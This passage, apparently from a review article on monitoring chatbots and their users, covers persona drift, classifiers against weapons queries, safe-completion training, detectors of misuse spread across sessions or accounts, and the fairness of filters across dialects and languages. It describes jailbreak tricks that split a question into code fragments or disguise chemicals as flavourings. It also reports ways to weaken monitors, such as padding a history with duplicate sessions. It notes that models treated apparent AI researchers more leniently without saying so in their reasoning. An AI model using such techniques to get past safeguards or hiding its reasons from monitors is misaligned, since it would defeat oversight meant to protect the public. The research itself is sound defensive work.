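The size of the drift depended on which AI judge scored it. The main judge's scores showed an average drop of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but scores from five judges differed even on whether the average was a drop or a gain. All five sets of scores did show that some models drifted more than others. A company could use such scores to compare two models, but whether an alarm set at a fixed score goes off might depend on the judge.

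Most of this drift looks harmless, such as a coding assistant's preference for Python. But some models broke a simple instruction to output only one command, and others wrote much longer answers than necessary. When agents had to continue the same coding task, the real session helped them choose the details of their next action. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information about the task, not to drift. An alarm that cleared the session's history could therefore make the agent worse at its job.

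The two studies also seem to disagree about coding, but they measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, and found that coding kept their models close to their default character. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about preferences and experiences. They could not reproduce their behavioural scores by steering a model along one axis in its activations. A claim that a model has or hasn't drifted means little unless it specifies the measure used.

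### Drift when no human is present

Models also drift when they talk only to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that conversations between models tend to settle into patterns of behaviour, called attractor states, regardless of the topic. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between AI models on 20 controversial topics, converted each reply into an embedding, and compared where the debates ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model. This also happened when the two copies had no assigned sides to argue.

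When two different models debated, each usually ended between its own usual endpoint and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measured this pull on a scale where 0 means that the model ended where it would have when talking to itself, and 1 means that it moved as far as its partner's usual endpoint. The average pull was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The same amount of drift may therefore reveal more about the other party when the model's pull is high than when it is low. These numbers may not apply to conversations with people, because people write differently from chatbots and the experiments measured text, not activations. Models also moved in directions that neither model's usual endpoint explained.

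Some of these endpoints are strange but not dangerous. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. As Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic found in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. A drift monitor should detect such a conversation, although no user was present to be harmed. The same behaviour might be much more worrying with a user who already believed that the chatbot had awakened.

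### Acting on a drift signal

Activation capping takes effect automatically, and only when the projection is too low. Developers who cannot change a model's activations have to correct the model with text, and the evidence for monitoring is weaker in their case.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* had models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations. Every four turns, four AI judges rated the students' symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns as the models stopped playing the role. The researchers tried three kinds of correction, each lasting only one reply. The table shows how much each slowed the decline once corrections could take effect.

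| Correction | On a fixed schedule | When drift passed a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the full role description | 35% | 38% |
| A general two-sentence reminder | 22% | 27% |
| New instructions based on the measured drift | not tested | 87% |

Timing the fixed corrections by measured drift gave no reliable advantage over a schedule. One likely reason is that a triggered correction has to wait until the model has already drifted, while a scheduled one can come earlier. Triggering also took more effort, since those conversations typically had four or five reminders or repetitions, compared with three on the schedule.

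The 87% result may overstate what monitoring can do. The monitor wrote its instructions using the same questionnaire that the judges used to score the results, so the model may have learned to satisfy the questionnaire without playing the student more convincingly. The study also tested an assigned role, not the default assistant. If the result carries over to the default assistant, a single number, such as a position on the Assistant Axis, would not be enough to write a good correction. A monitor would also need to identify the fault, for example that the model had stopped questioning an unsupported belief.

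Ding and colleagues tested a correction that needed no monitoring. They inserted one short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed the answer format they wanted. This restored assistant-like answers in nearly all the models they measured, with no sign of fading over the periods tested. The exchange stayed in the conversation, which may be why its effect lasted when the effect of the students' reminders faded. But on some formatting tasks, a similar exchange that did not mention the model's identity worked just as well, so the correction may work simply by refocusing the model on its instructions.

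### Checking answers for harm

A model in its default character can still give harmful answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models did so for 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions asked without any jailbreak. A monitor that detects only movement away from the assistant character could miss these answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system that looks directly for harm in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, which attackers could exploit. Some split a harmful question into fragments across a piece of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The newer system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the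 request and the answer together while the model is writing the answer.

Reading everything this way takes a lot of compute, so the final version works in two stages. A simple probe first scores the model's activations in every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. The probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

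Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. The table counts jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
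| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks, and no jailbreak worked on all eight questions. But the numbers are small, and one more serious jailbreak would have made its rate about the same as the previous two versions' rates. Experts working outside the paid programme did find jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the version with two classifiers in sequence.

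The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which figure is used for the older system. An earlier paper reported that the first system refused 0.38% of queries, more than seven times the new figure of 0.05%. In its own comparison, the new paper reports 0.073% for the older design, which makes the reduction about a third. Anthropic measured the 0.05% on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anyone.

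At such a low refusal rate, very few harmless users would notice the system, but most refusals could still be mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at least 98% of the refused queries would be harmless. Biologists and chemists could see more of these mistakes than most people, because the probe, used on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

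Developers can reduce such errors by training on harmless text that resembles the dangerous kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's system, found that adding examples from a list of harmless topics improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Early experiments also suggested that adding topics the classifier often blocked wrongly could reduce false positives. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design and trains and tests its probes on deliberately difficult harmless cases.

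### Training the model to give safer answers

OpenAI has tried to reduce the need to guess intent by changing how the model answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so a user could get the details by changing the wording.

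The newer method, called safe-completions, trains the model with a reward based mainly on its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, full instructions for a dangerous task might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general risks and refers the user to a licensed professional might get 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

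The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They first compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether their training used the method. The method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and kept safety about the same for prompts that were plainly harmless or malicious. Human reviewers judged answers from the version trained with the method more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also trained with the method, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differed in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence that the method helped.

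The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

Safe-completions still take intent into account. If a user says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. But the model responds to what the user has openly said and no longer has to infer hidden intent from an ambiguous request. This approach can also inconvenience honest users. GPT-5 did not have to judge the user dangerous to refuse specific figures for the pyrotechnics question, so a professional preparing a legal fireworks display would have had to find them elsewhere.

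The method is weakest against someone who accrues capability across many responses, because the training reward scores one response to one prompt. Each response they collect could earn a perfect safety score, so a drift monitor would have nothing to flag.

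## Experiments on inferring a user's intent and reading account histories

Safe-completion training rewards a model for giving a safe answer, not for correctly guessing what the user wants, but models still make such guesses. Companies can also search an account's history for signs of what the user intends or for what the user has already obtained.

### Estimates of the user inside the model

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found that the activations of several openly available chatbots contain implicit estimates of a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. A September 2026 study by Holmov, Huang and colleagues, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that three small open models estimate whether a user means harm. They tested whether this estimate affects refusals in one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

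Across 390 prompts, the estimate alone predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse (AUROC 0.94). When the researchers shifted the estimate from malicious towards benign without changing the requests, the model refused 62% of harmful requests, down from 98%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the model's estimate of the user's gender.

The prediction is weak evidence on its own, because a dangerous request makes its sender look malicious, and an estimate that merely reflected the request would also predict refusals. The intervention is stronger evidence because the requests stayed the same. But it may also have changed the model's internal assessment of the requests, and the comparison with gender can't rule that out. The model still refused most of the harmful requests, so its estimate of the user is only part of what determines a refusal.

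The estimate also doesn't clearly separate intent from manner. In all three models, the internal direction for malicious intent was nearly the same as the directions for a hostile tone, distrust of AI and low tolerance of AI errors (average cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). A rude or sceptical user might therefore get more refusals than a polite one who asks for the same thing. Holmov and colleagues warn that these estimates may be inaccurate or stereotyped, and that nobody should use them to make decisions about individuals. Storing the estimates under users' accounts would amount to profiling, as would storing positions on the Assistant Axis.

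Much larger models also respond to who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. The effect varied between models and between researchers. The models rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would usually miss it. A chatbot can therefore treat users differently based on who they seem to be, even if its developer never built a profiling system.

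### The same task with different purposes

A model that adjusts its help to the user's purpose should respond to changes in purpose but not to changes in wording. Most test sets can't show whether a model does this, because their malicious and harmless prompts also differ in subject and difficulty. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 matched sets designed to remove those differences. Each set contains benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. In an invented example, the owner of a burglar alarm, an unidentified user and a burglar might each ask why that type of alarm fails.

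The researchers gave each answer a utility score, calculated like the reward for safe-completions except that safety could only be 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models, with an average of 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these figures because they leave little room for safe help, but the average on ambiguous prompts was still only 0.48. Most of the lost utility came from unsafe answers, and a small rewording could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. Excessive caution was a smaller factor, since models that answered both the benign and the ambiguous version of a prompt safely scored only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one.

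GPT-5.4 also wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the tested models, graded the answers. This could have given either model an advantage, so the ranking is less reliable than the finding that all the models had trouble.

The results also complicate the case for safe-completions. The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a model to answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. Uppaal and colleagues found that such high-level answers were often unsafe, because explaining how something works can reveal its weak points without giving any steps. Models were much safer when they turned the request into a harmless task and answered that in detail, for example by explaining how to protect a car. The models were also less consistent across versions of a task when the user wanted an explanation or help with a fault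 than when the user wanted a plan.

### How users react to a refusal

A system that infers intent will wrongly refuse some honest users, and how much this bothers them depends on how it refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate eight exchanges each. Before each exchange, the researchers gave the participant a reason for the request. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be told that they were compiling a light-hearted book, or that they wanted jokes to turn against a group of people.

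The participants then read either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, or partial compliance. A partially compliant answer gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on, without mentioning the omission.

Participants' ratings depended mostly on whether the answer matched what they had expected, and the assigned motive made almost no difference. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine language models in the study seldom partially complied, and the reward models that developers use in training often gave partial compliance the lowest score.

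Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. Their evidence supports this for users' satisfaction but not for safety. Participants liked full answers best even when they were playing someone malicious, so their ratings can't show who should get one. Participants assigned malicious motives also reacted worse to refusals than those assigned benign ones, and the researchers wrote that detecting intent accurately would still add substantial value by directing refusals at the right people. They could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

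In the cost rule for acting on a flag, partial compliance lowers C_FP, the cost of treating a harmless user as a suspect. The reduction may be smaller than it appears, because a chemist who gets a vague answer and no explanation may not realise that the chatbot has withheld anything, and so has no reason to rephrase the question or complain.

### Counting components across an account

All of these experiments evaluate one request at a time. Any check that treats each conversation separately is weaker when a user spreads a task over several sessions. *Magnet*, the August 2026 proposal by Isak and Dressman, therefore keeps a record for each user ID.

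Before the detector runs, experts list the components that each kind of harm requires. For phishing, which uses fake messages to obtain people's passwords, the list might include a login form and an email template. After each session, a language model reads only the chatbot's answers and marks each component on the list as present (1) or absent (0). The result is a binary vector, a row of ones and zeros. *Magnet* combines a user's vectors with the logical operation OR:

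*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

The union *V* has a 1 for every component that has appeared in at least one session. *Magnet* flags the user ID when *V* contains a chosen fraction of any list. In this invented example, a web developer is building a shop's sign-in page:

| Session | Login form | Email template | Hosting instructions | Email-sending code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
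| Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wednesday's second login form adds nothing to the union, which already includes one. With the threshold at three quarters of the list, *Magnet* flags the developer on Friday. A reviewer would see which three of the four components the account had obtained, which is easier to check than a suspicion score alone.

### How the three detectors compared

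Isak and Dressman tested *Magnet* against two alternatives on 336 scenarios. The first, a per-session detector, judged the chatbot's answers in each session separately. The second, a compressed-history detector, selected the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resembled known types of attack and judged them together. All three used the same language model to judge.

The researchers call their test set balanced, and their percentages fit a split of exactly 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. With that split, *Magnet* caught 126 of the harmful scenarios and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless ones. The last two columns of the table and *Magnet*'s precision are calculated from the same split.

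| Detector | Precision in the test | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 4.2% | 0.17% |
| *Magnet* | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 3.6% | 0.21% |

Suppose one user in 10,000 is assembling something harmful. Among a million users, *Magnet* would catch 75 of the 100 attackers and flag about 35,700 harmless users. Its precision would be about 0.2%, compared with 95.5% in the test. For half its flags to be right, it could flag only about 75 harmless users in a million.

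Six false positives are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 7.6%, which gives a precision between 0.1% and 0.5%. The small counts also make the order of the detectors in the last column unreliable. In the test, *Magnet* caught only five more harmful scenarios than the compressed-history detector. Reading the history mattered far more than how the detector summarised it, since the per-session detector missed more than half of the attacks.

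The researchers also tested whether irrelevant or repeated material could hide an attack. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. When a history contained 25 copies of one session, the compressed-history detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up the 20 places. *Magnet*'s recall fell from 73% to 66%. But with up to 15 copies, the compressed-history detector did about as well or better.

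### Capability, intent and legitimate specialists

Isak and Dressman argue that a detector of intent gives an attacker only one obstacle, because a user can reword a request without changing what the chatbot produces. They would still use intent alongside capability, but as a separate signal with its own threshold. A single combined score would stop an organisation from being strict about one and lenient about the other.

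The main objection is that legitimate specialists accumulate the same components. The developer in the example needs a login form and an email template. A security trainer who runs phishing exercises for a company's staff may need the complete kit, and she will use it much as a criminal would, except that the company has agreed.

*Magnet* flagged 75% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless scenarios in the test, so a flag multiplied the odds that a user was an attacker by 0.75/0.036, or about 21. If 60% of web developers had accumulated enough components to trigger a flag, a flag on a web developer would multiply the odds by only 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, and would be almost worthless as evidence. The test could not measure how many developers would be flagged, because its harmless scenarios came from a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks. The failed attacks made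 those scenarios harder than everyday traffic in one respect, but they don't represent a year of a developer's work.

Time makes the problem worse, since *Magnet* never removes a component from the union. A harmless user can only move towards the threshold. Suppose a list has four components, each has a 2% chance of turning up in any session of a developer's normal work, and *Magnet* flags users who have all four. The chance that it has flagged the developer after *n* sessions is

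(1 − 0.98ⁿ)⁴

That is 0.1% after 10 sessions, 16% after 50 and 93% after 200. Deleting components after a month would protect such users, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait. Isak and Dressman keep every component because one that looks harmless may become significant only when a later session supplies the rest.

A company could reduce these errors by listing only components that are rare in legitimate work, or by requiring a larger fraction of the list, but it would then miss more attackers. It could also exempt people with a good reason. To exempt the security trainer, though, someone has to judge who she is and what she wants, which tracking capability was meant to avoid.

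The same method could come even closer to profiling. Isak and Dressman suggest using it to track delusional beliefs or a growing crisis over weeks or months, by assessing the state a user has accumulated instead of the capability. A detector that reads only the chatbot's answers can find a phishing kit in them, whatever the user is thinking. With a delusion, it could find the chatbot's encouragement of the belief but would have to infer whether the user held it.

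### Whether a longer history helps

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced *CSTM-Bench*, a benchmark with 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. It tests the specialist objection more directly, because half of the harmless scenarios are designed to resemble attacks. Each scenario has a written policy for one agent, such as a customer support agent that must not share credentials, and an attack is a series of sessions that leads the agent to break its policy.

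Azarafrooz compared three readers that used the same language model. One judged each session alone, another read all the user messages at once, and the last read only the 50 entries that a program ranked as most significant. All three were also tested on a harder version of the attacks, tuned so that individual sessions would look harmless to the first reader.

| What the reader saw | Attacks caught | Harder attacks caught | False alarms on lookalike cases |
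|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The reader given the full history caught the fewest attacks, even though the history contained everything in the other two inputs and fitted easily within the model's context window. It caught five of the harder attacks that the per-session reader missed, but missed six that the per-session reader caught. In those six, it seems to have overlooked a few suspicious sessions among many routine ones.

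Selecting entries also reduced the false alarm rate on lookalike cases from 50% to 21%, though with only 14 such cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 48%. Even at 21%, if one case in 10,000 were an attack and all the harmless ones were this difficult, only about one flag in 2,900 would be correct. On the 14 easy harmless cases, the per-session reader raised three false alarms and the others raised none.

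The written policies make the task easier than it would be for a general chatbot. A customer support agent has no legitimate reason to hand out credentials, whoever asks. ChatGPT serves developers, trainers and chemists, and one or another of them needs almost every component on a list of harms. Capability is therefore a better signal in a product with a narrow purpose than in a general-purpose one.

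### Linking evidence across accounts

An attacker with several accounts can avoid a detector that tracks a single user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or IP addresses, but a whole household or university may share an IP address. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) proposes linking requests by their content.

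The system gives each new request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then embeds the request with its context and clusters it with earlier requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

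Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless coding and web-browsing traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and counted a false positive whenever the monitor refused something in a harmless conversation. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linked monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and an ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. The advantage was larger at a ratio of ten to one, and may shrink further in a real service, where attacks are much rarer.

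Linking also led to earlier detection. At a more sensitive setting, the number of harmful steps before detection, in all but the worst 1% of attacks, fell from 37.2 with an ordinary monitor to 25.4 with the linked one. The linked monitor caught 85.0% of attacks at this setting and interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have had to interrupt 9.01% of them to catch as many attacks.

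Those rates are high for a system that refuses requests automatically. In a test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 4.30% would interrupt about 1,170 of the harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of flagged conversations would be harmful at the lower rate of 1.47%, even if the monitor caught every attack.

Security specialists would probably be mistaken for attackers more often than other users. The instructions for the model that reads the clusters include a warning that its policy can block legitimate defensive work. The experiment also used hacking-contest exercises as its attacks, so a student practising for a contest would have counted as an attacker. Brown and colleagues say they are not recommending that companies refuse contest exercises.

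Comparing accounts also creates a new source of error in judging users. Under its instructions, the monitor treats similar activity in separate sessions as strong evidence of organised misuse, but thirty students working on the same security assignment would produce the same pattern. During two months of attacks by six testers, the researchers found that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. In response, they removed duplicates and showed the model only the most suspicious examples. In testing, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same jailbreak across accounts.

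The design itself reduces privacy, because the system has to compare every request with material from other people's conversations, keep excerpts from the suspicious ones, and show them to a model that is deciding about somebody else. A novelist's question about hacking could become part of the evidence against a stranger without either of them knowing. But the system doesn't need to know anyone's name or build a profile of any one person. It reads more people's conversations than *Magnet* does but can store less about each of them.

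### Judging the request or the action

A monitor that reads a long history can still check it for different things. In their October 2026 benchmark, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user's harmful goal emerged over several requests. In others, the user was innocent and an outsider had planted an instruction in something the agent read.

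Two of the monitors saw the same history, but one was instructed to judge the requests as a whole and the other to judge the agent's actions. Both detected harmful users very well, with AUROC scores of 0.96 and 0.95, respectively. For planted instructions, the monitor that judged requests scored 0.52, barely better than chance, while the one that judged actions scored 0.985.

Both monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at catching harmful users. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it achieved the harmful goal. At settings that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, the monitor that judged requests caught 96% of the harmful users, but its first flag was well timed in at most 17% of cases. The monitor that judged actions caught 94%, and its first flag was well timed in at most 43%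 of cases. No set-up got above 50% on timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm in themselves.

Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. If a company wants to stop the agent from doing damage, a flag on the user's third innocent-looking request interrupts work before anything has gone wrong. If it wants to identify dangerous users, an early flag is desirable, but it is a prediction about a person. The false positive limit is also lenient. The researchers reported recall at a fixed false positive rate because F1 depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is rare outside benchmarks. If one user in 10,000 were harmful and the false positive rate were 10%, about 0.09% of the users flagged by the monitor that judged actions would be harmful.

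The benchmark also includes versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses. With most of the language models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the versions in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues, who describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", count these flags as errors because the agent behaved well. The flags are false alarms for model monitoring but might be correct for user profiling, because the user did ask for something harmful. A company that counted them as successes would be using a monitor of its agent to judge its users.

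## Tests for unequal treatment of user groups

A detector that flags 1% of harmless users overall may flag 0.5% of one group and 5% of another. Whether such a gap is unfair depends partly on the definition of fairness, and three common definitions conflict.

### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a company runs one detector on two groups of users. If the false positive rates are equal, harmless users in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. If recall is equal, the detector catches the same share of real cases in each group. If precision is equal, a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, so a reviewer can treat all flags alike.

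In this invented example, the detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both groups, but the harm is twice as common in group B as in group A.

| Per 10,000 users | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless users flagged | 99 | 98 |
| Precision | 45% | 62% |

The detector meets the first two definitions but not the third. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, *p*, shows why:

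*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise group A's precision to 62% without losing recall, the company would have to halve that group's false positive rate to about 0.5%. The detector would then be twice as likely to flag a harmless person in group B as one in group A. All three measures can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the detector never flags a harmless person.

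Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both results apply to a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and its maker replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

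A further problem with user profiling is that nobody knows how common harmful intent is in each group. If a company treats its reviewers' verdicts as the truth, the reviewers' prejudices will look like differences in base rates. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Such reviewers would confirm many false flags on speakers of African American English, and the detector's precision for that group would look high.

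### Dialects and languages

The best-known finding comes from Sap and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English than for standard English at nearly every threshold.

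In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests for AI-generated images. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, in five English dialects. The table compares NSFW-T, an open-source filter, with OpenAI's Moderation API.

| English dialect | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
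|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.21% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 0.09% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.21% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.25% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.17% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.17% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's filter caught fewer harmful prompts in all five dialects than in standard American English. Only the drop for Indian English was small enough to be due to chance. An audit that counted only false positives would still have passed the filter. If a company used such a filter to spot threats or suicidal messages, this weakness would leave dialect speakers with less protection, even though it may look like leniency towards them.

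Random typos that changed the prompts' embeddings by the same amount as dialect did moved NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so it does not simply flag unfamiliar text. The dialect prompts may still exaggerate the problem, because no native speakers checked them. A filter that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard English had an average gap of 11.5 points in false positives, which fell below 0.2 points when 1% of the training prompts were in dialect. This remedy may look easier than it is, because the training and test prompts came from the same automatic rewriting.

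Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes hate to oppose it. One system was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to recognise unsafe text).

| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
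|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The model could barely tell hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi (AUROC 0.54). Comparing false positives alone would miss this, because Hindi speakers had the lowest false positive rate of the eleven groups. The model did much better than a smaller version in nine languages but hardly any better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages grew as the model improved. These guard models normally judge requests to chatbots, so detecting hate speech is outside their usual task.

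Chatbots' own safeguards seem to vary less. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that two models' safety results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of their English results. The evidence on non-native English is less direct. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found that healthy multilingual speakers had about three times the odds of a false positive, but the system screened recorded speech for cognitive problems, not text for danger.

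Small samples can produce gaps like these by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and testers used 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by 9.2 points on average. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports a gap of 8 points in false positives between English and unidentified languages in a moderation system, but that gap is based on only 4 errors in 46 cases and 2 in 12.

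Auditing a chatbot's classifier for unequal treatment takes a lot of data because its errors are rare. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of one group's harmless requests and 0.1% of another's, testers would need about 47,000 such requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company has that much traffic, but outside researchers rarely do.

### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

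People can reveal their background by stating it or by how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two by asking models to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or White man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard English. Of the two open models tested, only Gemma 3 12B failed to answer some requests.

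Haq and Saldías estimate that a refusal was 7.5 percentage points more likely for Black users than for White users when users stated their identity in a biography. Refusals fell close to zero when users wrote in dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", but leaving out the biography probably explains most of the drop. Out of roughly 2,200 requests per version, Gemma gave evasive replies to 630 with the Black biography, 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English without a biography. Singaporean English did get fewer evasive replies than standard English, at 16.

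These failures may also have little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals, and the White biography received the most, with 15. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which a model might do because it was given only half a sentence. A model still treats users unequally if stating their race makes it more likely to evade the same task. Haq and Saldías warn that a chatbot that remembers a user's race could continue this unequal treatment in later conversations.

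In an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B read short user biographies before answering questions. The models withheld information more often from people whose biographies described limited English, less education or an origin outside the United States.

Some of these effects may be weaker in newer models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open models take on the identities of 15 kinds of people and perform simple tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. But Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time, more than its predecessors. The identity belonged to the character the model was playing, so this is only indirect evidence about how models treat users.

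### The group a prompt mentions

Other audits vary the group a request is about rather than the group the user belongs to. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay arguing that members of a group should not hold important jobs. A higher refusal rate in this test means more protection for the group. Among religious groups, the three models they tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists.

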